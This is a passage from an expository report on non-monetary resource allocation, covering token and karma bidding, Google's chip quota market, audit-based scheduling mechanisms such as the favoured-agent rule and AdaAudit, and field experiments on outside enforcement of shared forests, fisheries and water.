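Elokda and colleagues computed equilibrium bidding strategies for agents whose urgency was usually 1 and occasionally 10, and simulated 200 agents with 1,000 contests each. When agents cared enough about the future, both payment rules were nearly as efficient as the all-knowing dictator. They were also much fairer than the dictator in access and rewards, because an agent that had recently won had less karma left to bid.

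The results depend on how patient the agents are. Agents that care only about the present bid all their karma. If winners pay losers directly, all the karma then ends up with one agent at a time, and allocation among the others is no better than a coin toss. Paying into the pot preserves some turn-taking and did better on every measure at all the discount factors below 1 that were compared, but it requires someone to run the pot.

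Agents that don't discount the future bid 1 when their need is highly urgent and 0 otherwise, however much karma they have. Efficiency stays high, but a large balance no longer helps an agent win, so access becomes much less equal.

When half the agents were patient and half were not, the patient ones saved more karma and won somewhat more often. A small progressive tax on balances removed most of this advantage. The tax was 0.5% of the square of the balance, so an agent with 10 karma paid 0.5 and an agent with 20 paid 2.

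In the population where one agent in ten was highly urgent half the time, the dictator let this minority win 68% of its contests. Under karma, the minority won 44% of its contests and the other agents won 51% of theirs. Karma protects well against agents that exaggerate, but it disadvantages agents whose needs really are greater. To let them win more often, the designer would have to give them extra karma, and then someone would have to judge their need.

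These figures describe agents that already play the equilibrium. Elokda and colleagues leave open how agents would learn to bid well and whether the equilibrium is unique.

### Guarantees without money

*Online Resource Sharing* (2025) examines how much utility an agent can secure if the others don't behave as expected. Agents bid for one resource over T rounds, and an agent with a fair share of α starts with α · T tokens. A strategy is β-robust if it secures at least a fraction β of the agent's ideal utility, whatever the others do.

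Suppose an agent with a fair share of one quarter values the resource at 9 in a quarter of the rounds and at 1 in the rest. Ideally, it would get the resource in exactly the rounds it values at 9, for an average of 2.25 per round over all rounds. A strategy with β = 0.5 would guarantee it an average of at least 1.125, even if all the other agents bid only to shut it out. This kind of guarantee is useful to an authority that can't predict its users, because it doesn't require them to be rational or independent.

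*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) presents a mechanism that is also stable. In its example, a group of laboratories shares an instrument. The mechanism has an equilibrium in which every laboratory does well, and a laboratory that follows the equilibrium strategy is still guaranteed a fairly good outcome even if the rest collude. Stability is hard to achieve, and the paper cites a recent finding that Dynamic Max-Min Fair sharing, one of the simplest sharing rules, has no equilibrium among strategies that depend only on how much an agent values the current round.

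Designers can also take mechanisms made for money and run them with tokens. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method: give agents tokens in proportion to their fair shares, run the monetary mechanism in every round, and collect the payments in tokens. Once an agent's balance is too low to cover the largest possible payment, the system treats all its later bids as zero.

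Some conflicts remain whichever currency is used. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study agents that each own part of a shared pool and lend what they don't need. Suppose A and B each own 5 units per round. In the first round, A needs nothing and B takes all 10. In the second, both want 10. A rule that equalises each round separately gives them 5 each in the second round, so A ends with 5 in total and B with 15. Credit fairness gives A priority in recovering what it lent, so both can end with 10.

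But credit makes it harder to stop agents from misreporting their demand. Zahedi and Freeman prove that a credit-fair rule can be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would help one agent without hurting another, or it can give agents no reason to misreport, but it can't do both if it treats agents anonymously. The rule that equalises each round separately has both properties, but can leave agents with very different totals.

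### A token market at Google

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses an artificial currency to allocate several hundred thousand specialised chips for training machine-learning models. Administrators divide credits among teams according to the company's priorities. Software bids on each team's behalf, and about once a minute the system sets a price for each type of chip so that demand equals supply.

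The system replaced fixed allocations that administrators negotiated every quarter or half-year. Sivan and colleagues also reject a mechanism that shares the name Karma but has no bidding and gives priority to the team that has used least so far. If that team has a job worth 1 and another has a job worth 9, the job worth 1 goes first. In a simplified model with one type of chip, they prove that their market is Pareto efficient and approximately fair even when jobs differ in value.

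They stress that credits, unlike chips, are not zero-sum, because an administrator can give one team more credits without taking any from another. This makes the decision easier, but the chips are as scarce as before. Suppose two teams have 50 credits each and spend them all on a shared pool of 100 chips. The price is 1 credit per chip, and each team gets 50 chips. If one team receives another 50 credits and spends those too, the price rises to 1.5 credits, and the other team gets only about 33 chips although it still had 50 credits to spend.

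The wealth objection is weaker here because the budgets are meant to reflect each team's importance to the company. But administrators still have to decide which teams matter most. Teams also have no guaranteed quota, so the market suits jobs that can wait or stop halfway.

### Prices, tokens or quotas

Money prices work best when users are companies or have similar means, when needs differ widely, and when the authority can meter use and collect payment cheaply and has a good use for the revenue. They are a poor choice for something that everyone needs in similar amounts and some people can barely afford.

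Tokens are better when differences in wealth would distort the result and each agent's needs vary over time. The same agents must return often enough for saved tokens to be worth something, and be patient enough to save them. The authority must also prevent agents from opening new accounts to collect another starting balance.

An enforced quota is the simplest option for agents, who don't have to bid or plan a budget. It suits agents that value each access about equally, or that won't stay long enough to benefit from saving. It is also the natural choice when equal access is itself the goal, because neither money nor tokens guarantee it. An authority can combine the approaches by giving every agent a small free quota and charging for use beyond it, which protects basic access and still lets agents with urgent needs buy more.

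## Scheduling centrally and auditing claims of need

Quotas, prices and tokens all let the agents decide when to use the resource. A central scheduler instead collects what information it can about the agents and assigns every slot in advance.

### What a scheduler gains and what it needs

A scheduler with access to every agent's urgency could give each slot to the agent that needed it most, as the all-knowing dictator does. Even with access only to the agents' identities, a scheduler has two advantages over the self-organising agents of CA3NONY.

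It avoids the collisions that CA3NONY's agents have while they find their turns, because it can simply announce the rotation.

A central scheduler can also fill places that a fixed quota leaves empty. With eleven agents and ten resources, for example, it can leave out a different agent in each of eleven slots, so that every agent gets ten accesses instead of five or six.

To respond to need as well, the scheduler needs reports from the agents, which take time to send. If 16 devices each send a report before every slot, and each report takes 2% of a slot, the reports take up 32% of a slot. Reporting once every ten slots cuts this to an average of about 3%, but the scheduler then works with old information, which is of little use if urgency changes from one slot to the next. The agents also have to trust the scheduler, since an agent that suspects favouritism has less reason to wait its turn.

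The hardest problem is exaggeration. If the scheduler gives the resource to whichever agent claims the greatest need, and there is no penalty for exaggerating, every agent claims the maximum. The scheduler then can't use the claims to tell whose need is greatest, and can do no better than choosing at random.

Someone also has to enforce the schedule, because a timetable doesn't stop a device from transmitting in another device's slot. The authority needs the same inspections and penalties as it does for a quota, plus a way to find out what each device needs. Violations are easier to recognise than under a quota, though, because seeing the wrong device in a slot once is enough, without any record of earlier use.

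### The favoured-agent mechanism

A scheduler can discourage exaggeration without using money by auditing claims. Audits use up resources, so the scheduler wants as few as possible. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) work out the best rule for a single allocation. Each agent wants the resource and knows how much value it would create with it. The scheduler knows only how likely the different values are, but can audit any agent to learn its true value before deciding.

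The best rule is simple. The scheduler picks one agent as the favourite and sets a threshold. If no other agent makes a claim above the threshold, the favourite gets the resource and the scheduler audits nobody. If another agent does, the scheduler audits the highest claim, which may be the favourite's own, and grants it if it is true. If it is false, the resource goes to someone else. (When audit costs differ between agents, the scheduler subtracts each agent's cost from its claim before comparing.)

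Suppose A and B want the same slot. Their values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an audit costs 0.08, and A is the favourite. If the scheduler gives A the slot without asking, the slot is worth 0.5 on average. If B has claimed x, the scheduler can instead ask A as well and audit the higher claim. The higher of the two values is (1 + x²)/2 on average, so this is worth

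(1 + x²)/2 − 0.08.

The two options are equal when x²/2 = 0.08, or x = 0.4. The scheduler should therefore ignore B's claims unless they exceed 0.4.

Neither agent can gain by lying. If B's value is 0.3 and it claims 0.9, it either loses to a higher claim or faces an audit that exposes the lie. Exaggerating makes no difference to A when B claims less than 0.4, because A gets the slot anyway. When B claims more, A can win only through an audit, so a false claim fails. This holds even if each agent knows the other's value, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

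The next table compares the rule with two simpler ones:

| Rule | Audits per slot | Average value of the slot | Value after audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always audit the highest claim | 1 | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| Favoured agent | 0.6 | 0.656 | 0.608 |

A scheduler with full information would get 0.667. The favoured-agent rule gets 0.059 less. Audits account for 0.048 of that loss, and the other 0.011 comes from giving A the slot when B's value is higher. The second loss is small because it occurs only when B's value is below 0.4 and A's is lower still.

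In this example, the threshold is the square root of twice the cost of an audit, so it is 0.2 when an audit costs 0.02 and 0.8 when an audit costs 0.32. At a cost of 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and the scheduler should never audit.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule does better, even one with several rounds of claims and audits. They point out that the mechanism amounts to choosing a good default. For example, a manager picking a unit to lead a new project may already have one in mind and look into the others only if one of them makes a strong case.

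### Who gets the favour

In the example, A wins 58% of the time and B wins 42%, although their needs are the same on average. A wins outright whenever B's value is below 0.4, which happens 40% of the time. A wins another 18% of the time, when B's value is above 0.4 but A's is higher.

The scheduler can restore equal chances by tossing a coin before each slot to choose the favourite. Each agent then wins half the time, and the average net value is still 0.608, because the agents are identical and favouring either one gives the same average. Honesty is still the best policy for both agents, because it is best whoever the favourite is. In a repeated setting, the scheduler could instead alternate the favourite, which the agents can verify more easily than a coin toss.

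When the agents differ, it is usually best to favour one of them. Other things being equal, this is the agent with higher values, less variable values or a higher audit cost. Favouring agents with higher audit costs gives them a reason to make themselves hard to audit. Suppose auditing A costs 0.08 and auditing B costs 0.02. The scheduler favours A, and B wins 48% of the time. If B keeps such poor records that auditing it costs 0.125, the scheduler favours B instead, and B wins 58% of the time. An authority that lets agents keep their own records should therefore set a standard for those records, or ignore differences in audit costs that the agents can influence.

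Favouring one agent can also look like bias. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a government deciding which town gets a new hospital. If its rule favours one town, the others may put political pressure on the government, so it may be better to treat all towns alike even if doing so has some drawbacks.

The favour matters less in larger groups. With 16 agents like A and B, the threshold is still 0.4, but at least one of the other 15 is almost certain to exceed it, so the scheduler almost always audits the highest claim. It still needs only one audit per allocation, and the net value is about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for drawing lots. Auditing therefore adds more value as more agents compete, at least when their values are independent.

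The scheduler also needs to know how the agents' values are distributed. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study a scheduler that doesn't, and that wants the best result in the worst case. A favoured-agent rule is still among the best, but the threshold changes a great deal with what the scheduler knows:

- If it knows only that values lie between 0 and 1, it should take any claim above 0.08 seriously, because the favourite's value might be 0.
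- If it also knows that each agent's value is 0.5 on average and that the values are independent, the threshold is 0.58.
- If it knows the averages but the values may be related, it should never audit. B might make high claims only when A's value is high too, and the audit would then be wasted.

The threshold was 0.4 when the distribution was fully known. A scheduler with records of earlier audits can therefore do better than one that plans for the worst case.

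### Audits before and after allocation

The favoured-agent mechanism audits before it allocates, so a liar loses the whole resource. Auditing first is often impossible, because a device may need its slot immediately or the evidence may not exist until the agent has used the resource. A funding agency, for example, learns how good a research project is only after paying for part of it.

Audits after allocation deter false claims less than audits before it, because the agent has already had some of the benefit. Suppose a false claim wins a resource worth 1. If the scheduler audits every winner before allocation, the liar gets nothing. If it audits every winner halfway through their use of the resource and takes it back from liars, a liar still keeps a benefit of 0.5, which the scheduler can't reduce by auditing more often.

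Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study what a scheduler should do when audits are free but it can impose only a limited penalty. With few agents, the highest claim should win, but the scheduler should restrict the range of claims at both ends. With many agents, it should shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, and choose among them at random.

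Putting agents with low values on the shortlist keeps them honest. If the penalty takes away half the benefit, an agent that lies to reach the top still gets at least half of what a truthful top agent gets. An honest agent with little need must therefore have at least half the top agent's chance of winning, or it will lie.

Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, combines limited penalties with costly audits. In the two-agent example with an audit cost of 0.08, if the scheduler can take back half the benefit from an agent it catches lying, the best rule has a threshold of about 0.70. When one agent is above the threshold and the other below, the higher agent wins 89% of the time. When both are on the same side, the scheduler tosses a coin. It audits every winner that claimed to be above the threshold. An agent below the threshold wins 39% of the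 time if it is honest. If it lied, it would win 77% of the time but keep only half the benefit, so lying and honesty are worth the same to it.

The size of the penalty has a large effect on what the scheduler can achieve in this example:

| What a caught liar loses | Threshold | Value after audit costs |
|---|---|---|
| The resource and a fine of equal worth | 0.28 | 0.634 |
| The resource | 0.40 | 0.608 |
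| 80% of the benefit | 0.45 | 0.596 |
| 50% of the benefit | 0.70 | 0.544 |
| 16% of the benefit or less | none | 0.500 |

The top row uses an extension by Ben-Porath and colleagues in which all agents get the same benefit from the resource and the scheduler can fine liars. If the fine is as large as the benefit, the scheduler needs to audit only half as often when a claim exceeds the threshold. In the bottom row, audits deter so little that drawing lots is best.

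Limited penalties deter lying less in large groups, because an honest agent with little need is less likely to win and so has less to lose by lying. Li shows that the best rule changes from a single threshold to a shortlist as the group grows. If the scheduler can take back 80% of the benefit and audits are worth using at all, a shortlist is best for any group of five or more. A large organisation may therefore be right to choose at random among good applicants where a small one would pick the best.

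### Using future access as the penalty

When the same agents compete repeatedly, a scheduler can punish a lie by excluding the liar from later rounds. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, design a scheme that relies on this threat alone. In each round, every agent learns its value for the resource, between 0 and 1, and makes a claim. The scheduler gives the resource to the agent with the highest claim and can then audit that agent, but can't take the resource back. The agents know how one another's values are distributed, but the scheduler initially doesn't.

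They measure the expected number of audits and the welfare loss, which is the total value lost over all rounds compared with always serving the agent with the highest value.

The simplest version audits every winner with the same probability p and permanently excludes anyone caught lying. An agent gains at most 1 by lying and risks losing everything it expects to get later. With p = 10%, an agent that expects more than 10 in future benefits will therefore be honest. Agents with less to lose may cheat, but with K agents the total welfare loss is at most K(K − 1)/p, however long the game lasts. For two agents and p = 10%, this limit is 20. However, the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

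A fixed rate also wastes most of those audits, because early on agents have so much to lose that even a tiny risk of exclusion deters them. Near the end, even a high risk may not deter them. It is better to set the audit probability at 1 divided by the winner's expected future benefit.

Suppose two agents have values equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. If both are honest, each expects to gain about 0.37 per round. With 1,000 rounds to go, the scheduler has to audit only 0.27% of the time. With 10 rounds to go, it audits 27% of the time, and in the last three rounds it audits every winner. This comes to about 26 audits over 10,000 rounds and about 38 over a million. The number of audits grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, so a game a hundred times longer needs only about a dozen more.

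In the last few rounds, an agent may lie whatever the scheduler does, because it has almost nothing left to lose. But each agent can succeed with such a lie only once before the audit excludes it, so the total welfare loss doesn't grow with the length of the game.

### Letting agents correct the estimates

The calculation above assumes that the scheduler knows how much each agent expects to gain. In practice, the scheduler has to learn this from past rounds, and the agents can manipulate that data. It audits agents less if they seem to expect large future gains, so agents want to look successful.

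Dai and colleagues reduce the problem by basing the estimate on how often an agent wins instead of on the values it claims. But an agent can still wait to see whether the early data happen to favour it, and misbehave only if they do. In their example, this can raise the chance of a badly wrong estimate from 1/T to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the chance would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

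In their solution, AdaAudit, the scheduler asks all the agents whether a new estimate of one agent's win rate is wrong. If the estimate is too high, the scheduler will audit that agent too rarely, and the others have a reason to object because they would lose slots to its lies. If the estimate is too low, the agent itself objects because it would be audited too often. When anyone flags an estimate, the scheduler discards it and keeps collecting data while auditing that agent's wins. In the equilibrium they analyse, agents flag an estimate exactly when it is wrong by more than a factor of four.

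With K agents, the total welfare loss is then at most K², and the expected number of audits is on the order of K³ · log T divided by a minimum level that at least one agent's value never falls below. AdaAudit needs this minimum to convert win rates into expected benefits, and a reserve price can serve the same purpose.

The safety margins in AdaAudit make it much more expensive than the ideal version. In the two-agent example, its audit probability works out at 200 divided by the number of rounds left, so it audits every winner in the last 200 rounds. The next table compares it with fixed rates, assuming that agents are honest and leaving out the audits needed to form the estimates:

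| | Audits in 10,000 rounds | Audits in 1,000,000 rounds | Limit on total welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 10% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Fixed rate of 50% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 4 |
| AdaAudit | about 980 | about 1,900 | 4 |

Over 10,000 rounds, AdaAudit needs about as many audits as a fixed rate of 10%, although it guarantees a smaller loss. It needs far fewer audits only in much longer games.

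The limit for a fixed rate holds in every equilibrium, while for AdaAudit, Dai and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium with these properties exists. Even in that equilibrium, an agent may understate its need so that a rival wins by lying and is excluded. This can't happen often, because every time the agent does it, it gives up a slot it could have had.

### How far the audits can be reduced

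Dai and colleagues also prove limits on any scheme of this kind. For some distributions of values, the welfare loss must grow at least in proportion to the number of agents. If the expected number of audits is below a certain constant, then in some cases the loss must grow at least as fast as √(T/log T). Both limits hold even if the scheduler knows the distributions, so they come from the weakness of the penalty, not from a lack of information. It is still not known whether a fixed number of audits could keep the loss from growing as the game gets longer.

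A 2026 revision of the paper adds two kinds of imperfect audit. In one, the winner can distort the result by up to a fixed amount, as a firm might by adjusting its accounts. The limit on the welfare loss stays the same, because if every agent can get away with exaggerating by 0.1, they all do, and the agent with the highest value still makes the highest claim.

Random errors are more dangerous because they can permanently exclude honest agents. If an audit gives an arbitrary result with probability ε, the limit on the welfare loss gains a term proportional to ε · T · log T. This is tolerable if errors become rarer as the game gets longer, for example if ε is at most 1/√T, but not if the error rate is fixed. If each audit had a 1% chance of wrongly showing that an honest winner lied, the roughly 980 audits in the 10,000-round example would almost certainly lead to at least one of the two agents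 being excluded by mistake. A real authority would want to repeat an audit before excluding anyone, or suspend agents instead and audit more often to make up for the milder penalty.

Like any suspension, exclusion also means little to an agent that can return under a new name.

### Auditing each claim separately

So far, the agents have been competing for a single resource. An authority may instead want to set each agent's quota according to its need. If there is enough capacity, the authority can handle each claim separately.

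*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) solves a problem of this form. In its example, students report their own scores on a home exam and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised test. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat require that honesty is always an agent's best strategy and that an honest agent never gets less than it deserves. Within those limits, they want to minimise both the number of audits and the bias, which is the average amount by which agents get more than they deserve.

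The best rule sets a floor. Anyone who claims no more than the floor gets the floor without an audit. Above it, the probability of an audit rises with the claim t:

audit probability = (t − floor)/(t + penalty),

where the penalty is what a caught liar has to pay on top of losing the whole grant. Suppose needs range from 0 to 1, the floor is 0.4, and there is no extra penalty. An agent that claims 0.8 faces an audit half the time. If it is lying, it gets 0.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.4. It could have had 0.4 for certain by being honest.

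If needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule audits 23% of claims. The average grant is 0.58 and the average need is 0.50, so the authority needs 16% more capacity than it would with full information. Lowering the floor reduces this excess but requires more audits. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their requirements can improve on one measure without doing worse on another.

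The rule works better when few agents have very low needs, because the floor then gives away less. On the distribution of American SAT scores, it kept the average bias below 5% while auditing about 20% of students. The rule keeps agents honest even if the authority doesn't know the distribution of needs, which it uses only to choose a good floor. For each agent, the authority can estimate the distribution from the other agents' claims, which adds at most 1/n to the average bias with n agents.

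Audits that give the right answer only on average are much harder to use, because an honest agent may have a bad day. The authority can no longer treat every discrepancy as a lie. Meir and colleagues instead adjust the payments so that honesty has the highest expected payoff. In their simplest version, an agent that claims x faces an audit with probability x. It gets x + 1/4 if there is no audit, and 2s − 3/4 if an audit measures its need as s. If its true need is t, it can expect

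(1 − x)(x + 1/4) + x(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2tx − x²,

which is highest when x = t.

When needs are spread evenly, this version audits half of all claims and has an average bias of about 0.083. It must also be able to charge an agent up to 3/4. With accurate audits and the same maximum penalty, the earlier rule would need to audit only about 12% of claims for a similar bias, so noise roughly quadruples the number of audits in this case. Meir and colleagues have not proved that their rules for noisy audits are the best possible, so later work may narrow the gap.

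### When auditing claims is better than counting uses

An authority that only counts usage can enforce strict turn-taking, which gives each agent its turn regardless of need. The value an auditing scheduler can add depends mainly on how much needs vary. With two agents whose values range from 0 to 1, the favoured-agent rule raises the net value from 0.5 to 0.608 per slot. If the values range only from 0.4 to 0.6 and an audit still reduces the net value by 0.08, the gain is about 0.001. Collecting the claims would then take away more value than using them could add.

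In repeated settings, the length of the relationship also matters. For the two agents with values between 0.2 and 1, turn-taking yields 0.6 per round on average, and always serving the agent with the higher value yields 0.733. Over 10,000 rounds, the difference adds up to about 1,333. AdaAudit's guarantee allows a welfare loss of 4, and 980 audits at 0.08 each reduce the gain by about 78, so the scheduler gains roughly 1,250. Over 50 rounds, the difference is only 6.7, and the possible welfare loss of 4 and the reduction of 4 from auditing every round together exceed it.

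The need must also leave evidence that an auditor can examine. An auditor can check how many messages a device had waiting or how many patients a hospital treated, but can't easily check how much a driver minded being late. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a scheduler should disregard any part of a claim that it can't verify and instead use the average value among agents with the same verifiable facts. Audits therefore help the scheduler little when those facts are a poor guide to need.

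Finally, longer quota periods and tokens provide some of the same benefit without audits. The case for a scheduler with audits is therefore strongest where agents can't judge when to hold back, or where some persistently need more than an equal quota or token budget would give them.

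## How people respond to an outside enforcer

The design rules so far treat an agent's willingness to comply as fixed, so that only the inspection rate and the penalty can change its behaviour. People often limit what they take even without a penalty, and an outside enforcer can strengthen or weaken that restraint. Most of the evidence comes from villages that share a forest, a fishery or a water supply.

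### What lasting commons have in common

In the communities that Elinor Ostrom studied, monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Users also helped make the rules and had a cheap way to settle disputes. In some of the Spanish irrigation systems she described, farmers took water in turn. Monitoring took almost no extra effort because the next farmer in line was already waiting at the ditch and had good reason to notice if the one before ran over time.

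Case studies like these show that users can run a commons without a state or a market, and they suggest how. But they can't show that the monitors caused the success. A community that appoints monitors may also have more trust among its members or depend more on the resource, and either could protect the resource without any monitoring. Case studies also can't show what happens when an outsider introduces the same arrangement. That requires an experiment in which someone other than the communities themselves decides which of them get monitors.

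### The firewood experiment in Colombia

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested an outside rule on 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia, who played in 14 groups of eight. In each round, each villager privately chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, and spent the rest on paid work. Collecting firewood paid better, but it eroded the soil and polluted everyone's water. Most participants knew a similar problem from home. A table showed their points for every combination of their own months and the group's. Each point was worth one peso, and the average participant earned 7,884 pesos, slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

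The group does best if everyone collects for 1 month, which gives each person 645 points. But if the other seven do that, the eighth can get 891 by collecting for 8 months. In equilibrium everyone collects for 6 months and gets 155.

All groups first played at least eight rounds with no rule and no talking. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds, but couldn't make threats or agree to share the money afterwards. The other five still couldn't talk, but now faced a limit of 1 month. After each round a monitor rolled a die and, if the number was even, drew one participant's number from a hat and checked that person's choice, so each participant had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected. Violators lost 100 points for every month above the limit.

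The expected penalty was 6.25 points per extra month (a 1/16 chance of losing 100 points). When everyone else complies, a second month of collecting is worth 43 points, so the expected penalty was about a seventh of what the deterrence condition requires. Full compliance would have taken a penalty of about 690 points per extra month at the same inspection rate, or an inspection rate of 43% at the same penalty. Cardenas and colleagues deliberately chose weak enforcement because they thought it typical of the rules such villages face.

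Standard theory still predicted an improvement, because an extra month of collecting adds little to a person's earnings once the forest is heavily used. If the other seven collect for 5 months each, a person gains 7 points by going from 4 months to 5, which is worth the risk of a penalty, but only 4 points by going from 5 to 6, which is not. The equilibrium therefore falls from 6 months to 5. Each person would then get 293 points before penalties and 268 after, which is 73% more than the 155 points they would get at 6 months.

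### What the rule did

The next table gives the averages per person and round. The points are net of penalties.

| | Last 3 rounds before the change | First 3 rounds after | Last 3 rounds after | All 9 rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, with the rule | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 | 3.40 |
| Months, with talking | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| Points, with the rule | 403 | 537 | 366 | 449 |
| Points, with talking | 369 | 455 | 470 | 471 |

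The rule worked very well at first, and participants collected for less than 2 months on average in the first round. Collection then gradually rose, and by the end it had returned to exactly its earlier level, while earnings were lower. Talking had a smaller effect at the start, but the effect lasted.

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule made people worse off. That is true of the final rounds, but over all nine rounds the regulated groups averaged 449 points, compared with 377 over the eight rounds before the rule. The final rounds probably deserve more weight in judging a permanent rule, since earnings were still well below their early peak, but relying on them means extrapolating from three rounds in five groups.

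Members of one of those five groups came close to full compliance and were earning 641 points at the end. In the other four groups, earnings fell from 373 to 296, not far from the 268 that the theory predicted under regulation. The theory's main error was predicting that people would earn only 155 points without the rule. They earned more than twice as much because they were already holding back.

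### Crowding out and other explanations

Cardenas and colleagues argue that the rule crowded out people's concern for the group. They measure this concern by how far each person's choice fell below the choice that would have earned them the most, given what the others did. The gap was 3.53 months just before the rule and 1.66 at the end. Without the unusual group, it was 0.39 at the end, which is statistically indistinguishable from pure self-interest. They cite similar findings elsewhere, including one that Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community when nobody offered them compensation. One possible mechanism, which they take from earlier work on common resources, is that users no longer feel a moral duty to protect a resource once an outside controller takes responsibility for it.

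The measure is weak because people who ignored a penalty worth 6 points would have produced the same figures. Average collection across the five groups was 4.13 months both before the rule and at the end, so the gap narrowed only because the penalty had reduced the most selfish choice from about 7.7 months to about 5.8. Ignoring the penalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because collection rose in the four ordinary groups, probably by about half a month.

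Penalties account for part of the fall in earnings. At the collection levels in those four groups, they should have taken about 24 of the 77 points lost per person per round. The rule would have looked less harmful if the authority had spent the penalty money on something the villagers wanted.

Participants may also have feared the inspections at first and then learned how rare they were. Over nine rounds, a participant had a 56% chance of never facing one. If so, more frequent inspections might have kept collection low, but no group had them. Or participants may have lost faith in one another. The monitors announced the group's total after every round, so a villager who kept to 1 month could see that others did not. Many people cooperate only as long as others seem to. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no groups that played on without either change, although choices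 were stable in the first stage, which makes a spontaneous drift less likely.

The explanations call for different remedies. If users' fear of enforcement is fading, the authority should inspect more often. If they have lost trust in one another, it should help them see who complies. If the rule itself has weakened their motives, more enforcement has to replace the restraint they used to show voluntarily. I find the evidence for pure crowding out suggestive at best, but a weak rule can still work well at first and later do no better than having no rule.

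### Adding a rule where people can already talk

In the firewood experiment, no group had both the rule and the chance to talk. Velez and colleagues tested that combination in Colombian fishing communities. Groups of five played ten rounds with open access, then ten more under one of five arrangements: talking alone, one of two outside rules that differed in how strictly the experimenters enforced them, or talking combined with either rule. Rules and talking reinforced each other in some cases but not in general, depending on the region and the rule.

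Lopez, Murphy and colleagues, in *Does Government Regulation Complement Existing Community Efforts to Support Cooperation?*, found more encouraging results among mollusk harvesters on Colombia's Pacific coast. Participants could sanction one another for contributing too little to a common fund. The experimenters then added a government rule with either a high or a low penalty, and both versions complemented the community's own efforts. The weak rule may have done so much worse in the firewood experiment because villagers there could respond to a neighbour who took too much only by taking more themselves.

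Users and the state can also share enforcement. *Co-enforcement of Common Pool Resources*, a study of Chilean fisheries, tested an arrangement in which fishers paid for monitoring against poachers and the government set the penalty, and found that this could reduce poaching. Each side does the job it does best, since fishers are already on the water and only the government can impose a heavy fine.

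### Who does the enforcing

People also care about how an enforcer got the job. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied this by having about 1,540 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives play a variant of the public goods game. In the usual version, described in F1000's *Legitimate authority?*, each player divides tokens between themselves and a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among everyone. In a group of ten, a player who gives one token gets back only 0.2, so a selfish player gives nothing.

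In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) gave some groups of farmers a monitor who could punish low contributors. Having a monitor raised contributions, and the increase was larger when the farmers had elected the monitor than when the monitor was chosen at random. Both kinds of monitor came from the farmers' own community, however, so the experiment doesn't show how the farmers would have responded to an outsider, such as an official from the capital.

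*Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by peers was more effective than punishment by a central authority, but adds that an authority elected by the group is more effective than peers. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), groups failed to stop free riding when everyone kept their own power to punish. When participants could transfer that power, those who cooperated but didn't want to punish gave it to others who were willing to, and cooperation lasted.

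Imposed authorities can work too. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) reports an experiment that grouped participants by how cooperative they were. Under an imposed institution with monitoring and high punishments, even the uncooperative groups mostly followed rules that demanded large contributions. When groups voted on how the institution developed, the uncooperative ones did not reach this level of cooperation. People who would rather not contribute have little reason to vote for strict rules, but voting on rules is different from electing an enforcer. An authority that expects such users may do better to set the penalties itself and let users choose who applies them.

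Consultation alone doesn't seem to create legitimacy. FCDO's *Metaketa Initiative (Community Policing)*, a summary from the British foreign ministry, describes trials in six countries in which police forces held town hall meetings and started foot patrols. The trials reached an estimated nine million people, but crime didn't fall and people didn't become more willing to cooperate with the police. Many forces carried out the programme unevenly, and officers changed posts too often to get to know residents. Policing is very different from sharing a forest, but the results are still relevant to an outside authority that plans to win people over with meetings.

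### Community monitors in six countries

The largest test of Ostrom's monitoring principle took place in 747 communities. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, combined six randomised trials in which governments or non-governmental organisations introduced monitoring by community members:

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
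|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | groundwater | drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | surface water | pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | groundwater | drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | forest | overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | forest | extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | forest | overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The organisers trained and paid the monitors, who reported on the state of the resource to their neighbours and, in most countries, to the body that managed it. The programmes ran for 12 to 15 months and tested the effect of information more than punishment, since the monitors had no new power to fine anyone.

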